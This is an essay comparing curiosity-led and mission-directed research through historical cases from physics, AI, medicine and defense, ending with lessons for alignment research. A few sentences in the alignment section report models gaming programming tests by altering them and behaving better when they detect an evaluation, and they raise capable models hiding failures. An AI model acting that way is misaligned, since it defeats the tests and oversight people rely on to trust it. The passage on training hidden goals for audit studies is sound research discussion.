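William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote in 1857 that hydrodynamics, the study of moving fluids, was "second to none in the beauty of its mathematics." He disliked the usual picture of atoms as hard lumps because it seemed to explain the properties of matter only by assigning them to the atoms. In January 1867 his friend Peter Guthrie Tait showed him a device that made smoke rings. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858 that a similar ring in a perfect, frictionless fluid would last forever. Within weeks, Kelvin announced that atoms were vortex rings in a perfect fluid filling all of space.

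*The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) describes how much the vortex theory of atoms seemed to explain. The rings would be as permanent as atoms, different linked rings could be different elements, and their vibrations might account for the colors of light each element emits. Many Victorian physicists also liked the idea that only God could have created such rings.

The theory lasted about thirty years, mostly in Britain. Kelvin gave it up around 1887, after concluding that the rings were unstable and failing to derive gravity or magnetism from them. Others took longer to abandon it. Kragh quotes Albert Michelson, who measured the speed of light, as writing in 1903 that the theory "ought to be true even if it is not."

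Defenders of the vortex theory of atoms could save it by blaming the difficulty of the mathematics or by changing the vortices. Tait thought the general collision of two rings might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. When simple rings implied that a mercury atom had about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom, George FitzGerald suggested thicker rings or worm-shaped vortices. Kragh concludes that no experiment refuted the theory and that physicists abandoned it out of exhaustion, because it never produced the promised results.

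The work on vortex atoms had some lasting value. J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron in 1897, had learned much of his method from it, and mathematicians still use Tait's results on knots.

### SU(5) and the decay of the proton

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces are aspects of one force. Their theory, called SU(5) after its mathematical symmetry, fitted the fifteen basic states of each family of matter particles neatly into a set of five and a set of ten. It also explained why the charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly, which had looked like a coincidence.

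The same symmetry implies that protons eventually decay. The simplest version of the theory gave them an average lifetime of at most about 10³¹ years, so at least about 100 protons a year should decay in a tank that holds 10³³ of them. The IMB detector, a large tank of water in an Ohio salt mine, started taking data in 1982. By 1983 its physicists had seen no such decays and had ruled out the simplest version, nine years after Georgi and Glashow proposed it.

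More complicated unified theories predict longer proton lifetimes, and physicists are still testing them. The detectors were also useful for studying neutrinos. In 1987 IMB and a Japanese counterpart, Kamiokande, detected neutrinos from an exploding star, and in 1998 Kamiokande's successor found evidence that neutrinos have mass.

### Naturalness and supersymmetry

Naturalness is the expectation that a basic constant of physics should not depend on an extremely precise cancellation between much larger numbers. In *Lost in Math?*, the Cambridge philosopher Jeremy Butterfield (2019) gives the example of a theory that obtains a value of one millionth by subtracting 1,000,000 from 1,000,000.000001. A tiny change to either large number would greatly change the result. The mass of the Higgs boson, a particle connected with how other particles get their mass, seems to depend on such a cancellation.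 Butterfield describes it as the difference between two numbers that agree in their first fourteen digits.

Physicists recognized this difficulty in the late 1970s and came to call it the hierarchy problem. Supersymmetry offered an attractive solution. It gives every known particle a partner, and the partners' effects on the Higgs mass cancel those of the known particles without fine adjustment. This works only if the partners are not too heavy, so they should have been within reach of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which began its main research program in 2010. Giudice (2017) notes in *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era* that naturalness became more popular because it pointed to discoveries that existing machines could make. Many particle physicists expected to see new particles, according to *Two Notions of Naturalness* (2018), though some had long been skeptical.

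Physicists at the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012, but no supersymmetric partners. Theorists changed their views gradually. *Status and Implications of BSM Searches at the LHC* (2014) concedes that the results had dashed the "most naive expectations," but says it is too early to worry because naturalness was only ever a rule of thumb. *The little-hierarchy problem is a little problem* (2015) uses probability theory to argue that the missing particles were no reason to doubt natural theories. By 2017, when naturalness had guided the search for new particles for about four decades, Giudice thought the data had changed most theorists' thinking.

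Theorists still disagree about whether the hierarchy problem was a good question. In *What is the Hierarchy Problem?* (2025), Peskin argues that physicists cannot make progress on the field's major questions until they can explain the nature of the Higgs boson. In *Natural Philosophy versus Philosophy of Naturalness* (2020), a theorist looking back over 35 years calls the field's interest in the problem an "obsession" and says the problem never seemed urgent.

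### Hand-built knowledge in AI

For decades, many AI researchers tried to write human knowledge into their programs, such as chess strategy or how the mouth forms vowels. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that this approach attracted researchers because it helped in the short run and was personally satisfying. Progress then leveled off, he wrote, and general methods that could use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, overtook the approach.

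Sutton gives four examples. In chess, a computer that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go went through a similar change about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods started to beat hand-built ones in the 1970s. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed visual features, especially after one won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

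Sutton's history is a little too simple. Grandmasters helped engineers tune how the chess computer evaluated positions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year that people also design the structure of neural networks. For example, the designers of the networks that won in vision built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. But later language models have mostly strengthened Sutton's case. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements, and his staff entered millions of them over several decades. Language models learned far more common sense from ordinary text.

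### Whether beauty led physics astray

In *Lost in Math* (2018), the theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that the foundations of physics have stagnated for decades because physicists select theories for their beauty. She mainly criticizes supersymmetry, naturalness and the multiverse, the idea that our universe is one of many. In her view, a sense of beauty mostly reflects what worked in the past, so it gives no assurance that a new theory is true. She also thinks too many physicists crowd into a few research programs.

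Butterfield agrees with much of this, including the complaint about crowding, but thinks physicists already treat beauty as a fallible guide. He adds that a field can get stuck without having made a mistake. Physicists using present designs would need an accelerator about the size of the Milky Way to reach the energies where they expect quantum effects of gravity, and better taste would not remove that obstacle.

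Wilczek (2018) points out in *Has elegance betrayed physics?* that symmetry helped physicists discover the standard model, their current theory of particles. He attributes the slow progress since then largely to that success, because the standard model is hard to improve. He thinks Hossenfelder's real target is the self-satisfaction of theorists who believe that good ideas need no tests. "We need more beautiful ideas, not fewer," he writes. Glashow (2019), whose own SU(5) theory had failed in its simplest form, replies in *Long Lost Love* that beauty is not at fault even if physics has been derailed.

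Physics World's *The trouble with beauty* doubts that physics is lost and cites the discoveries of the Higgs boson and gravitational waves. But those discoveries confirmed predictions from the 1960s and the 1910s, so they don't answer a complaint about newer ideas. Wilczek's example of the standard model is stronger, but it comes from a period when accelerators could test many new proposals within a few years. It supports a taste for beauty that experiments regularly correct, while Hossenfelder's objection is to what happens once those experiments stop.

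### Years on Bayesian machine learning

In *Two rules for good research taste*, the AI researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes how the same attraction can mislead an individual. As a young researcher he was good at programming, but he was fascinated by methods that had strong theoretical justification and used mathematics he could barely grasp. He thought mastering them would give him truths few others could reach.

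Garriga-Alonso chose Bayesian machine learning. A standard neural network learns one value for each of its internal numbers, whereas a Bayesian one keeps a probability for each possible value and updates those probabilities as data comes in. Philosophers have argued that this is the optimal way to handle uncertainty. Garriga-Alonso spent years learning and trying nearly every technique in the field, until he could invent new ones almost mechanically, and only then understood why the approach would never work. He felt that the senior researchers must have known and had not told him.

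He did have some evidence when he began. PILCO was then the only successful algorithm that learned a model of its surroundings and used it to choose actions. It worked because it estimated its own uncertainty, but its success turned out to be close to a one-off.

Garriga-Alonso now avoids research that needs a lot of mathematics and is promising but has no impressive results. He also distrusts ideas that work only for infinite quantities, and advises people to build on methods that have already succeeded. The rule about promise fits the historical cases well. Maxwell's theory matched the speed of light and Dirac's accounted for the electron's spin almost immediately, while the theory of vortex atoms remained only promising for three decades. The advice to build on successful methods does worse, because in 2005 it would have discouraged many students from studying neural networks. He acknowledges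 an exception to the rule about infinity, since a theory of infinitely wide networks led to a practical method for training large ones.

Other people can reinforce a mistaken taste. Alexander Terenin won two prestigious paper awards for mathematically demanding work in a neighboring area, but became increasingly convinced that many of his contributions had little to do with the most important problems in machine learning. Byrnes (2024), in *Some (problematic) aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia*, warns about an intuitive sense of what finished work should look like, with novelty and cleverness as an example. Someone guided by that sense could win prizes for years without noticing that the question was minor. But Terenin and Garriga-Alonso both wrote after losing faith in their earlier work, and colleagues who still find Bayesian methods useful would judge that work differently.

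### Where a sense of beauty comes from

McAllister has a theory that covers both the successes and the failures. He argues that scientists come to find beautiful whatever features their successful theories have had, and calls this process the *aesthetic induction*. Scientists give a feature, such as a certain kind of symmetry, weight in proportion to how well theories with that feature have done so far in experiments and observations, though they seldom do this consciously. If those theories keep succeeding, scientists start to expect and enjoy the feature, and they favor new theories that have it.

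Taste therefore lags behind the evidence. A single new result barely changes the track record of a long line of theories, so scientists can keep finding a feature beautiful for years after it has stopped being useful. A new kind of theory also tends to look ugly at first, even if it is right.

One of McAllister's examples is the nineteenth-century taste for mechanical explanation. Since Newton, physicists had explained heat, fluids and much else through the motion of matter. By 1884 Kelvin judged whether he understood something by whether he could make a mechanical model of it. The taste faded when mechanical models of electromagnetism became absurdly intricate and theories without such models did better.

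Vortex atoms were beautiful by the standards of that period. A century later, symmetry had the best record because of the standard model, and SU(5) and supersymmetry offered more symmetry. On McAllister's theory, the physicists who liked these ideas had learned a real lesson from past successes and applied it beyond the range where it held. Hossenfelder raised the theory with Wilczek and Steven Weinberg, who also helped build modern particle physics, and Butterfield reports that both were sympathetic.

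McAllister sees little evidence that scientists in any field have found an aesthetic feature that reliably goes with success, and he doesn't conclude that beauty is a sign of truth. He argues that if such a feature exists, the aesthetic induction is at least as likely to find it as any other method, but that could take a very long time. Familiarity could instead explain much of the pattern his theory describes. The psychologist Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people come to like things simply by seeing them often, and students mostly see successful theories.

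The theory implies that a new field should be prone to fashions, because a single result can greatly change a short record. Suppose, as a simplification, that E is the average score of all theories with a certain feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the average is now 0.8. One complete failure would lower it to 0.76 if there were already twenty such theories, but to 0.53 if there were only two. If those two had instead averaged 0.2, one complete success would raise the average to 0.47. Sparse autoencoders may be a recent example of such a fashion in interpretability.

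Newcomers to such a field will also bring tastes from the fields they trained in. A physicist may look for a few simple laws and a biologist for a catalog of parts, and neither preference has yet proved a reliable guide to neural networks. If the field measures success badly, its members will learn to admire whatever scores well.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The cases differ most in how soon somebody could check the idea.

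| Case | What taste favored | First strong check | Did rivals keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | An answer | At once (speed of light); after 23 years (radio waves) | Yes |
| Dirac | An answer | At once (spin); after 4 years (positron) | Yes |
| Number theory | A question | Proof | Yes, on other ciphers |
| Heat-loving bacteria | A question | Within a few years | Yes, with other enzymes |
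| Vortex atoms | An answer | None in 30 years | Yes, mainly outside Britain |
| SU(5) | An answer | After 9 years | Yes |
| Naturalness | An answer | After more than 30 years | Few who rejected naturalness |
| Hand-built AI | An answer | Piecemeal, over decades | Yes, sometimes very few |

Quick checks limit how long a wrong idea can mislead scientists. Georgi and Glashow's SU(5) theory was as beautiful as supersymmetry and just as wrong in its simplest form, but it misled physicists for a much shorter time because it predicted a proton lifetime that experimenters could test with a tank of water. Supersymmetry has many adjustable masses, so when experimenters found no partner particles at one energy, theorists could move them to a higher one, much as FitzGerald could change the shape of his vortices.

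Rival ideas help explain what happened after a failure, but not which ideas were right, because they were present in most of the successes and most of the failures. Physicists who gave up vortex atoms could turn to the electron, and AI researchers could turn to neural networks because a small group had kept working on them when they were unfashionable. Particle physicists had less to fall back on. Many of the best-known alternatives to supersymmetry were also attempts to make the Higgs mass natural, so the LHC results counted against them too.

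It also seems safer for scientists to use taste to choose a question than to choose an answer. Brock would have learned something true about hot springs whatever he found there, while Kelvin's theory could be right only if matter was made of vortices. But taste can also lead scientists to a bad question. Johannes Kepler tried to explain the relative sizes of the planets' orbits by fitting regular solids between them, and astronomers now regard those sizes as accidents of the solar system's history. Taste in answers can also work very well when a measurement can check it, as it did for Maxwell and Dirac.

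These comparisons suggest that alignment researchers should use taste to find questions, and ask early what result would show that their favored answer is wrong. The mechanism in each case gives this advice some support, but the number of cases adds hardly any, because people chose them already knowing the outcomes.

### Survivorship bias

The survivorship bias that makes Newton and Darwin a poor sample affects these cases too. Someone who hears about Brock probably won't hear about the microbiologists of the 1960s who studied other odd bacteria and found nothing that anybody used. A funder needs to know what share of curiosity-led projects end in great discoveries, but a list of great discoveries can at best show what share of them came from curiosity.

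Suppose 80% of breakthroughs came from curiosity-led projects. If half of all projects were curiosity-led, curiosity-led projects were four times as likely as directed ones to produce a breakthrough. If 95% were curiosity-led, directed projects were nearly five times as likely to produce one. The list of breakthroughs is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a count of all the projects.

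The list is still unrepresentative even with famous failures included. People remember vortex atoms because Kelvin was eminent and the theory was grand, whereas a typical failure is a thesis that nobody cites. The four failures here are therefore unusually long and expensive, and the four successes are unusually valuable. The even split is a choice of presentation, so it doesn't show how often taste succeeds.

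Both lists omit good ideas that nobody pursued because they looked ugly or dull to the people in charge. We can count Dirac's distaste for quantum electrodynamics as a mistake only because other physicists pursued the theory anyway and it succeeded.

A case history also can't show what would have happened otherwise. Without Brock, somebody else might have found a heat-resistant polymerase once Cetus needed one, since many other microbes live in hot water. Maxwell's theory would have been harder to replace. To estimate how much taste contributes, a researcher would have to start from a list of projects drawn up before their results were known, or trace every technology in some class back to its origins, including those with dull histories.

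## What mission-directed programs achieved

People who prefer theories of impact can also point to famous cases, mostly mission-directed programs. When a problem looks urgent, somebody usually calls for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo. But other programs with similar ambitions achieved much less.

| Program | Goal | Science at the start | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb | Fission discovered three years earlier; no working reactor | $2.2 billion | Successful test in July 1945, two bombs used in August |
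| Apollo, 1960–73 | A person on the moon before 1970 | Principles known, rockets too small | $19.4 billion | First landing in July 1969, five more by 1972 |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021 | Several vaccine designs almost ready | About $18 billion by late 2020 | First vaccinations in December 2020; about 64 million doses by the end of January |
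| US war on cancer, from 1971 | The conquest of cancer | Causes of most cancers unknown | $105 billion by 2009 at the National Cancer Institute alone | Cures for a few cancers, slow progress on most |
| Fifth Generation project, Japan, 1982–92 | Computers that reason and converse | Logic programs that solved small problems | About $400 million | Fast specialized machines that few people wanted |

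In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion and the Apollo program cost $98 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts Apollo's cost through the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. That is roughly twice the Research Service's figure after adjusting for inflation, so all such totals are approximate.

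### A bomb, a moon landing and a vaccine

By 1942 physicists knew that a uranium atom can split and release neutrons that split other atoms. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated in Britain that a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry was possible. Nobody knew the best way to produce the bomb material, so the Manhattan Project's managers paid for uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium plants in Washington State at the same time. The final cost was about fifteen times the original estimate.

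The Manhattan Project's managers changed their methods without changing their goal. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos, the project's design laboratory, found that plutonium made in reactors splits spontaneously too often. In the bomb they had planned, it would have started reacting too early and fizzled. Within weeks the managers reorganized the laboratory around a different design that used explosives to compress the plutonium, and the laboratory tested it a year later.

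According to Logsdon (1970), in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, Apollo required no technological breakthroughs, only an extension of capabilities that engineers already had or were studying. The extension was still large. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun thought a landing would take about ten times the performance of existing Soviet rockets.

Operation Warp Speed was the American government's program to develop, make and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. In *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues credit it with cutting vaccine development from the usual ten years to ten months. But most of the science was done before those ten months. The two fastest vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania,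 spent the 1990s trying to turn mRNA into medicines. Funders rejected her applications, and the university demoted her. One obstacle was that the immune system attacked injected mRNA as if it came from a virus. In 2005 Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that replacing one of mRNA's chemical building blocks with a slightly altered version largely prevented the attack.

Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, four months before Operation Warp Speed began. The program mainly helped by paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and by spreading the risk over six candidates of three types. Regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine first, and Pfizer took no development money from the program, only an advance order worth nearly $2 billion.

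Karikó had a practical use in mind throughout, so her success wasn't due to curiosity alone. Reviewers still judged her proposals not worth funding, which shows that impact forecasts can be wrong.

### Cancer and the thinking computer

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Some of its backers, who often cited Apollo, hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. The biologist Sol Spiegelman objected that the plan was like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The National Cancer Institute had put much of its effort into finding viruses that cause human cancers, but most cancers turned out to have other causes. In 1976 Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus found that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene, which pointed researchers toward damage to a patient's own genes as a cause of cancer.

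The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer was only about 5% lower in 2005 than in 1950. It has fallen further since, partly because fewer people smoke. The cancer program also funded a great deal of basic biology that later drugs depended on, so it was more successful at supporting basic science than at fighting cancer directly.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to overtake the American computer industry. Its researchers planned machines that would use many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, and they expected this to make translation and conversation possible. The machines they built performed over 100 million logical steps a second, about the speed they had aimed for. But by then ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough that few customers needed special ones. Writing down enough rules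 to make a computer intelligent proved far harder than running them quickly, as other AI researchers of the period also found.

American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis was another disappointment, even though it received an average of $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980, the same as Apollo. The Congressional Research Service points out that the research had several goals, which sometimes conflicted: varied sources of energy, commercial success and a clean environment. New energy technology also had to win private buyers, whereas the government was the customer for the bomb and the moon rocket.

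### The transistor at Bell Labs

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had a company mission but gave its researchers a lot of freedom. In *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962), the economist Richard Nelson used its records and conversations with its staff to reconstruct how it invented the transistor.

Telephone networks in 1945 depended on vacuum-tube amplifiers, which were bulky and used a lot of power. Physicist William Shockley thought he could make an amplifier from a semiconductor, a material such as germanium that conducts electricity less well than a metal. Bell's managers put him in joint charge of a group studying solids, with about half a million dollars a year, enough for twenty to thirty scientists. In its early reports, the group gave its purpose as advancing knowledge about semiconductors and didn't mention amplifiers.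 The managers liked the project because it might lead to many different devices.

Shockley calculated that an external electric field should control the current through a semiconductor. When the group tried this in 1946 and 1947, the effect was about a thousandth of the predicted size, and sometimes in the wrong direction. His colleague John Bardeen proposed that electrons were getting stuck at the surface. While testing that idea, Bardeen and Walter Brattain placed two metal contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that switching on a current through one increased the current through the other. This gave them an amplifier that worked on a different principle from Shockley's.

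The explanation involved minority carriers, the few moving charges in such a crystal whose sign is opposite to that of the rest. Physicists had been ignoring them. Once Shockley saw that they mattered, he designed a better transistor on paper, and Bell had a reliable version by 1951.

A theory of impact written in 1945 would have included a step that was wrong, and a strict manager could reasonably have stopped the work after the first measurements. Nelson found no sign that anyone listed the options and calculated which was best, and nobody had yet thought of the design that eventually succeeded. He also thought that good scientists can often sense that a line of work is promising without being able to explain why to a research director. However, people interested only in surface physics might not have understood the significance of the two contacts. The group recognized at once that it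 had an amplifier because several members wanted one.

The company also steered its scientists, mostly through hiring. It employed no geneticists and few organic chemists. James Fisk, the president of Bell Labs, saw "no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business," but managers distinguished between the two when they had to. In 1932 Karl Jansky opened the field of radio astronomy while studying static on transatlantic radio calls, but the company barred him from working in it, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. Senior scientists could explore for longer than new ones, but a scientist whose new interest stayed useless to the company eventually had to return to relevant work or leave.

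Nelson thought scientific promise was a good guide to commercial value only for a company whose products are so varied that almost any advance in the right field will help one of them. He thought basic research made no sense for many organizations. The transistor also owed a lot to directed work, because wartime radar research had taught metallurgists to make very pure germanium.

### DARPA's program managers

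The US government created the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958 in response to the first Soviet satellites. About a hundred program managers make most of its decisions. They usually come from universities or companies and stay for three to five years. A manager designs a program, receives a budget and chooses the teams without needing a vote from outside reviewers. Managers often fund rival approaches and stop funding teams that miss their milestones.

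George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the mid-1970s, wrote a list of questions that its program managers still have to answer. They include what the program is trying to do, who cares, what difference success would make, and which midterm and final "exams" would show whether it is working. Answering them requires a theory of impact, but a manager who backs an unproven idea against reviewers' advice also needs taste.

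A good test can lead to quick progress, as it did in DARPA's race for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, the best entrant covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. But a system can also pass a test without being useful. In its speech program of 1971 to 1976, DARPA asked for a system that understood 1,000 words with few errors. A team at Carnegie Mellon University succeeded, largely by restricting speakers to sentences from a small artificial grammar. The system was of little use to anyone who wanted to talk normally, and DARPA declined to fund the next stage.

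*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, 2018) argues that this model suits research that has a mission, concerns a technology at an early stage, and takes place where existing institutions fail to carry good ideas forward. Technologies commonly improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they mature. A mature technology mostly needs steady improvement, which companies already pay for. Without a mission, a manager has no basis for deciding which projects to stop. All three conditions applied to mRNA in the early 2010s, when DARPA began to fund it, including through a grant of up to $25 million to Moderna.

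DARPA's reputation rests on its successes, especially the network that grew into the internet, so survivorship bias is a problem here too. DARPA can also stop projects, so its failures cost less and are easy to forget.

### Nelson's question

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the moon couldn't solve the problems of its poor city neighborhoods. Part of the answer is political, since people who agree about a moon landing may disagree bitterly about schools or housing. Boston Review's *Back Down to Earth* similarly argues that large parts of the public would oppose newer proposed missions such as reducing inequality.

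Nelson thought a lack of know-how also mattered. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he contrasted medicine, which can now prevent or cure many diseases, with the teaching of children, which has improved little. His fullest explanation is in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002). He argued that know-how advances quickly where people can run experiments away from everyday practice, get sharp, reliable feedback, and find that the results still hold in practice. Aircraft designers can do this with wind tunnels. Teaching methods that work in experimental schools have seldom worked as well elsewhere, partly because nobody can specify exactly what the successful teachers did.

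Good experiments can make up for missing theory. Sailors used limes against scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because the instruction to swallow lime juice was precise and the result was obvious.

In 2008, Nelson and the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz turned these ideas into rules, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes. By these rules, research is likely to solve a social problem quickly if a technology contains most of the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution, if people can judge the results by uncontroversial standards, and if a standardized core already exists to improve. Vaccines meet these conditions, but methods of teaching reading do not. When a problem does not meet them, Nelson and Sarewitz advised governments to present the research as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure.

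### Three conditions for a successful mission

A simpler version of these ideas has three conditions: researchers already know the underlying science, they can measure success, and failures show up early.

| Program | Known science | Measurable success | Early failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes, within months |
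| Transistor | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| War on cancer | No | Partly | Often only after years |
| Fifth Generation | No, for intelligence | Yes for speed, no for intelligence | No |
| Energy after 1973 | Partly | No, the goals conflicted | Often not |

The successes meet the conditions better, but that is expected because the conditions come from cases like these. The exceptions are more informative. Bell's physicists lacked a crucial piece of the science and found it because their experiments failed within months and in an instructive way. The physicists at Los Alamos had a similar experience with plutonium. So it doesn't seem strictly necessary to know the science in advance when feedback is quick.

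In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Four decades later there was still no licensed HIV vaccine, even though vaccine trials count infections in the same way for HIV as for COVID-19. HIV mutates very quickly and hides in the body's own cells. Almost nobody clears it naturally, so researchers had no example of successful immunity to copy.

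The cancer program made faster progress on childhood leukemia than on many solid tumors. Doctors treating childhood leukemia could count cancer cells in the blood and bone marrow, so they learned within weeks whether a combination of drugs was working. Five-year survival rose from about 10% in the 1960s to about 90%. For many solid tumors, doctors had to wait years to see whether patients lived longer. Leukemia cells are also more vulnerable to chemotherapy, so quick feedback doesn't explain the whole difference.

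The Fifth Generation and DARPA's speech program both hit their numerical targets without giving their sponsors what they wanted. A numerical target is therefore not enough to satisfy the condition about measuring success. The target also has to be one that can't be met on a technicality, such as landing on the moon.

### How governments choose their missions

Governments tend to launch mission-directed programs when success already looks likely, so the programs' successes are weak evidence that fixing a goal makes research productive. Logsdon gives unusually clear evidence of this for Apollo. In December 1960 President Eisenhower, whose advisers expected a lunar landing to cost $34 billion to $46 billion, refused to approve one. In March 1961 President Kennedy put off the decision. In April, after the Soviet Union sent the first person into space, he asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson for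 a space program with "dramatic results in which we could win," and listed several possibilities. NASA already had a study concluding that a landing by 1967 was feasible. Kennedy chose the moon largely because engineers could tell him that the United States had a good chance of getting there first.

People outside the program were less confident. Physics Today's *Reflections on the Moon* (1969) recalled that a reasonable bookmaker would have given thousand-to-one odds against a landing in the 1960s. Those odds suggest Apollo was harder than Logsdon's account makes it look, but Kennedy was relying on people who had studied the problem for years.

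Suppose a government considers twenty missions, launches the four that look most feasible and succeeds with three. The 75% success rate would reflect well on its advisers, but nobody could infer from it how the other sixteen would have gone. The war on cancer is useful evidence because politicians went ahead even though the science wasn't ready, but it is only one case.

The successes also happened during a war, a superpower rivalry and a pandemic, when money and cooperation were easier to get, and nobody compared the programs with equally well-funded scientists who chose their own problems. Henrekson, Stenkula and Sandstrom (2024) argue that governments are still adopting mission programs with little critical inquiry and that academic studies of them are scarce.

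### Which parts of alignment resemble Apollo

Alignment includes at least two kinds of goal. One is to prevent misbehavior that people have already seen, such as a model cheating on programming tasks by altering the tests. The other is to establish good grounds for believing that systems more capable than today's will behave well in situations nobody has tried.

Preventing known misbehavior in AI models meets the conditions for a mission-directed program fairly well. Nobody fully understands why training changes a model's behavior, but developers have treatments that often work, just as sailors used limes against scurvy without knowing why they helped. Developers can retrain the model on better examples or have a second model check its output. They can also count how often the misbehavior happens, so they know within days whether a treatment has reduced it. A program manager with a budget,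 rival teams and the power to stop projects could do well at this work.

Measurement is the weak point of mission-directed AI safety research, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. In Nelson's account, progress requires that results away from practice predict results in practice. Rocket engineers had many reasons to doubt their ground tests, but an engine could not perform differently because it detected a test. Like DARPA's speech program, a safety program could therefore meet its target, but the models could still misbehave in ordinary use.

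Assurance about more capable systems meets none of the conditions well. Researchers have no established theory of how a training method's effects change as models become more capable. Success is also hard to measure because it means that something didn't happen. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the standard 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 0.3%, or almost 3,000 failures a day in a model that handles a million requests a day. Even that bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, which nobody can check for a model that doesn't exist yet. The worst failures could also appear late, in a model capable enough to hide them.

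In these respects assurance looks more like cancer in 1971 than like the moon in 1961. If a president asked for it by a certain date, no expert could answer as Johnson's advisers did in 1961. Some parts of the problem still suit a directed program. For example, researchers can train a hidden goal into one of today's models and test whether auditors who don't know the goal can find it. The audit gives a clear result within weeks, but researchers also need basic science to learn whether goals that arise by accident look like planted ones.

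The transistor group is a better model than Apollo for that basic science. Its managers chose a field where advances would probably matter, hired people who wanted an amplifier as well as people who wanted to understand semiconductors, and let them change direction when an experiment surprised them. Nelson's limit also applies. A company that trains, tests and monitors its own models can use many different findings about how they work, so it can reasonably judge such research by its scientific promise. A small nonprofit with a single auditing tool can use far fewer unexpected findings, so it has more reason to ask for a specific theory of impact. It also faces the problem that energy researchers had after 1973, because its tool will protect people only if AI companies use it.

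## Studies that trace technologies back to their research

Famous discoveries and programs can't show how much useful research began as curiosity, because people chose them as examples knowing how they turned out. In tracing studies, investigators try to avoid this problem by starting from a set of finished technologies. They list the pieces of research each technology depended on, classify each piece by its original purpose, and count how many fall in each category. The result seems to support curiosity-led research if most pieces came from scientists with no use in mind, and missions if most came from people working on a stated problem.

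In four such studies, the estimated share of basic or curiosity-led research ranges from almost nothing to about 70%. The estimates differ largely because the investigators chose different technologies, looked back over different periods, and defined "basic" differently.

### Twenty weapons

The US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. In 1965 its director of research and engineering, Harold Brown, ordered a study, called Project Hindsight, of what the money had achieved. Teams of scientists and engineers took 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a transport aircraft and a howitzer, and looked in each for anything that an older model had lacked. They asked the engineers where each new idea came from, then asked that source the same question, and continued until they reached the person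 who had started it.

The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, counts "events," each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The teams documented 710 events. The howitzer they studied needed only five to seven, such as a better steel and a way to weld aluminum, while the step from the Minuteman I missile to Minuteman II needed about 50.

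Hindsight classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Of the science events, 98% were responses to a recognized problem, so about one event in the whole list came from undirected research.

The teams also noticed that having a specific application in mind didn't by itself predict whether anyone would use the research. It seemed to matter more that the scientist knew which engineers needed the answer, and that those engineers knew who was working on it. But the teams studied only research that somebody had used, and scientists whose work went unused may have known just as many engineers, so the finding may not be useful advice for anyone writing a theory of impact.

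Hindsight's biggest limitation was how far back it looked. The teams generally traced technology back to 1945 and science to 1935. If an older weapon already contained a cruder version of a technology, they went back only as far as that weapon. Fewer than 16% of the technology events depended on science done after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. The missile engineers relied on Newton's laws, for example, but those were too old to be counted. Hindsight's final report acknowledges that the study can't support a valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research.

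### Five innovations with longer histories

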